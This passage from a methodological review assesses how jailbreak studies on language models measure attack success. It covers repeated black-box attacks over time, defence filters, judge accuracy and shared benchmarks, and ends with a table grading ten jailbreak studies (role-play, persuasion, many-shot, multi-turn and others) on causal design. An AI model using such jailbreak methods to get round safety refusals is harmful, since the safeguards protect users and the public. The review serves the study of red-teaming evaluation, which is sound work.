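The paper has a long section of "ablation studies" that measure whether prompts made for one model work on others, how many tokens the prompts contain, how long the attacks take to run, and how success changes over time. These measurements are useful for comparing attacks, but none of the studies removes part of an attack, so they don't show which part is responsible for its success.

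The test over time is the most informative. Chu and colleagues repeated the black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's weights, every two weeks for seven months in 2024. On GPT-3.5, success fell for every attack but one in mid-February, when the model's name switched to a new snapshot. Testing every two weeks makes it much easier to link the drop to the update than two tests months apart would. GPT-4 stayed on the same snapshot throughout, and its results changed little. Chu and colleagues attribute the small fluctuations to minor updates, though sampling noise could also cause them.

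They also tested eight defences. One filter cut the success of most attacks based on well-known templates to nearly zero. They attributed this to the templates' repetitive patterns, which is a reasonable explanation of why the filter catches these attacks, but it isn't evidence that the patterns made the models comply.

Their judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 94.8% of 640 randomly chosen responses, compared with 75.6% for phrase matching. It gave each response three labels, one of which tested whether the response merely repeated or translated the question, and it counted a success only if all three were positive. However, they published this agreement only for all the responses together. The roughly 33 disagreements could be spread evenly across attacks or come mostly from one or two, since a random sample of that size would contain fewer than 40 responses per attack.

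### What standard benchmarks fix and leave open

Shared benchmarks remove some of these problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses one evaluator to compare a model's responses to the same requests with and without an attack, so differences in the difficulty of the requests can't explain a gap between the two sets of results. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested several models under identical conditions in August 2026, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

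Both designs measure total effects. Either one would have measured the 66-point gain from the role-play wrapper that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, but not how much each of the wrapper's three components contributed.

Comparing success rates between models also doesn't, by itself, show why an attack works. If an attack succeeds twice as often on one model as on another, the difference could come from how each model handles the scenario, the output format or the request itself.

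A comparison between models can mislead even when the same evaluator scores all of them, because its errors can differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study of a single attack on two models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the order reversed, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

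Total effects still matter to a company deciding whether to release a model, because it needs to know how often attacks succeed. A benchmark with a direct-request arm is a good way to find out. Fixing the model requires more detail about why the attacks succeed.

### When one success is enough

If an attack gets a model to produce dangerous instructions even once, the model has a weakness. Ordinary attack papers don't need a matched control, a factorial design or an equal budget to show this, because that conclusion doesn't depend on why the attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of attacks as an "existence proof" and criticise only papers that compare success rates. Security researchers have good reason to report a weakness before they understand it, since the developer can start to respond straight away.

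To prove that a jailbreak can work, a paper needs a real success, so someone with the right expertise should read the response. If the paper claims that the attack got past a refusal, it also has to show that the model refuses the direct request, preferably over many attempts. A success on the fiftieth attempt still counts, but the paper should report the other 49 attempts.

A hundred failed attacks don't prove that a model is safe, as the range of results on GPT-5.1 shows. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one success doesn't show how consistently an attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Claims about safety, success rates or effort need a sensible sample of requests, a stated budget and a reliable judge.

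A high ASR shows that a jailbreak works, but a claim about why it works needs the designs in the earlier sections. Many papers report a high ASR and then name a mechanism without using those designs, often in a single sentence. The study of adversarial poetry, for example, showed that verse prompts can get harmful answers from many models, but not that a change of style alone is enough.

### The main studies on the same criteria

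The table grades ten studies on how well their main comparison could attribute success to a component. A "no" is not necessarily a fault in a study with another purpose. "Components crossed" means the study tested combinations of an attack's parts. "Judge checked" means people checked the judge's errors separately in each arm. Weaker safeguards, such as a pooled check or agreement between several judges, are graded "partly". "Fixed versions" includes open-weight models. A benign arm puts harmless requests through the same treatment. A dash means the criterion is not graded.

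Chowdhury and colleagues get a "no" for replicates because they collected only one response for each combination of prompt version, wrapper, model and request. They get a "partly" for benign counterparts because they included them in other tests but not in the factorial experiment.

| Study | Matched control | Components crossed | Equal budget | Judge checked | Replicates | Fixed versions | Benign arm |
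|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, persuasion | Yes | No | Yes | – | Yes | – | No |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, tense | Partly | No | Partly | – | No | – | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, role-play | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Jordan, earlier refusals | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | No |
| Kim and colleagues, many-shot attacks | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly | No |
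| Zhang and colleagues, multi-turn attacks | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight attacks | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| *A Causal Perspective*, causal graph | No | No | Yes | – | No | – | No |
| Chu and colleagues, 17 attacks | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Fang and colleagues, 30 rebuilt attacks | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
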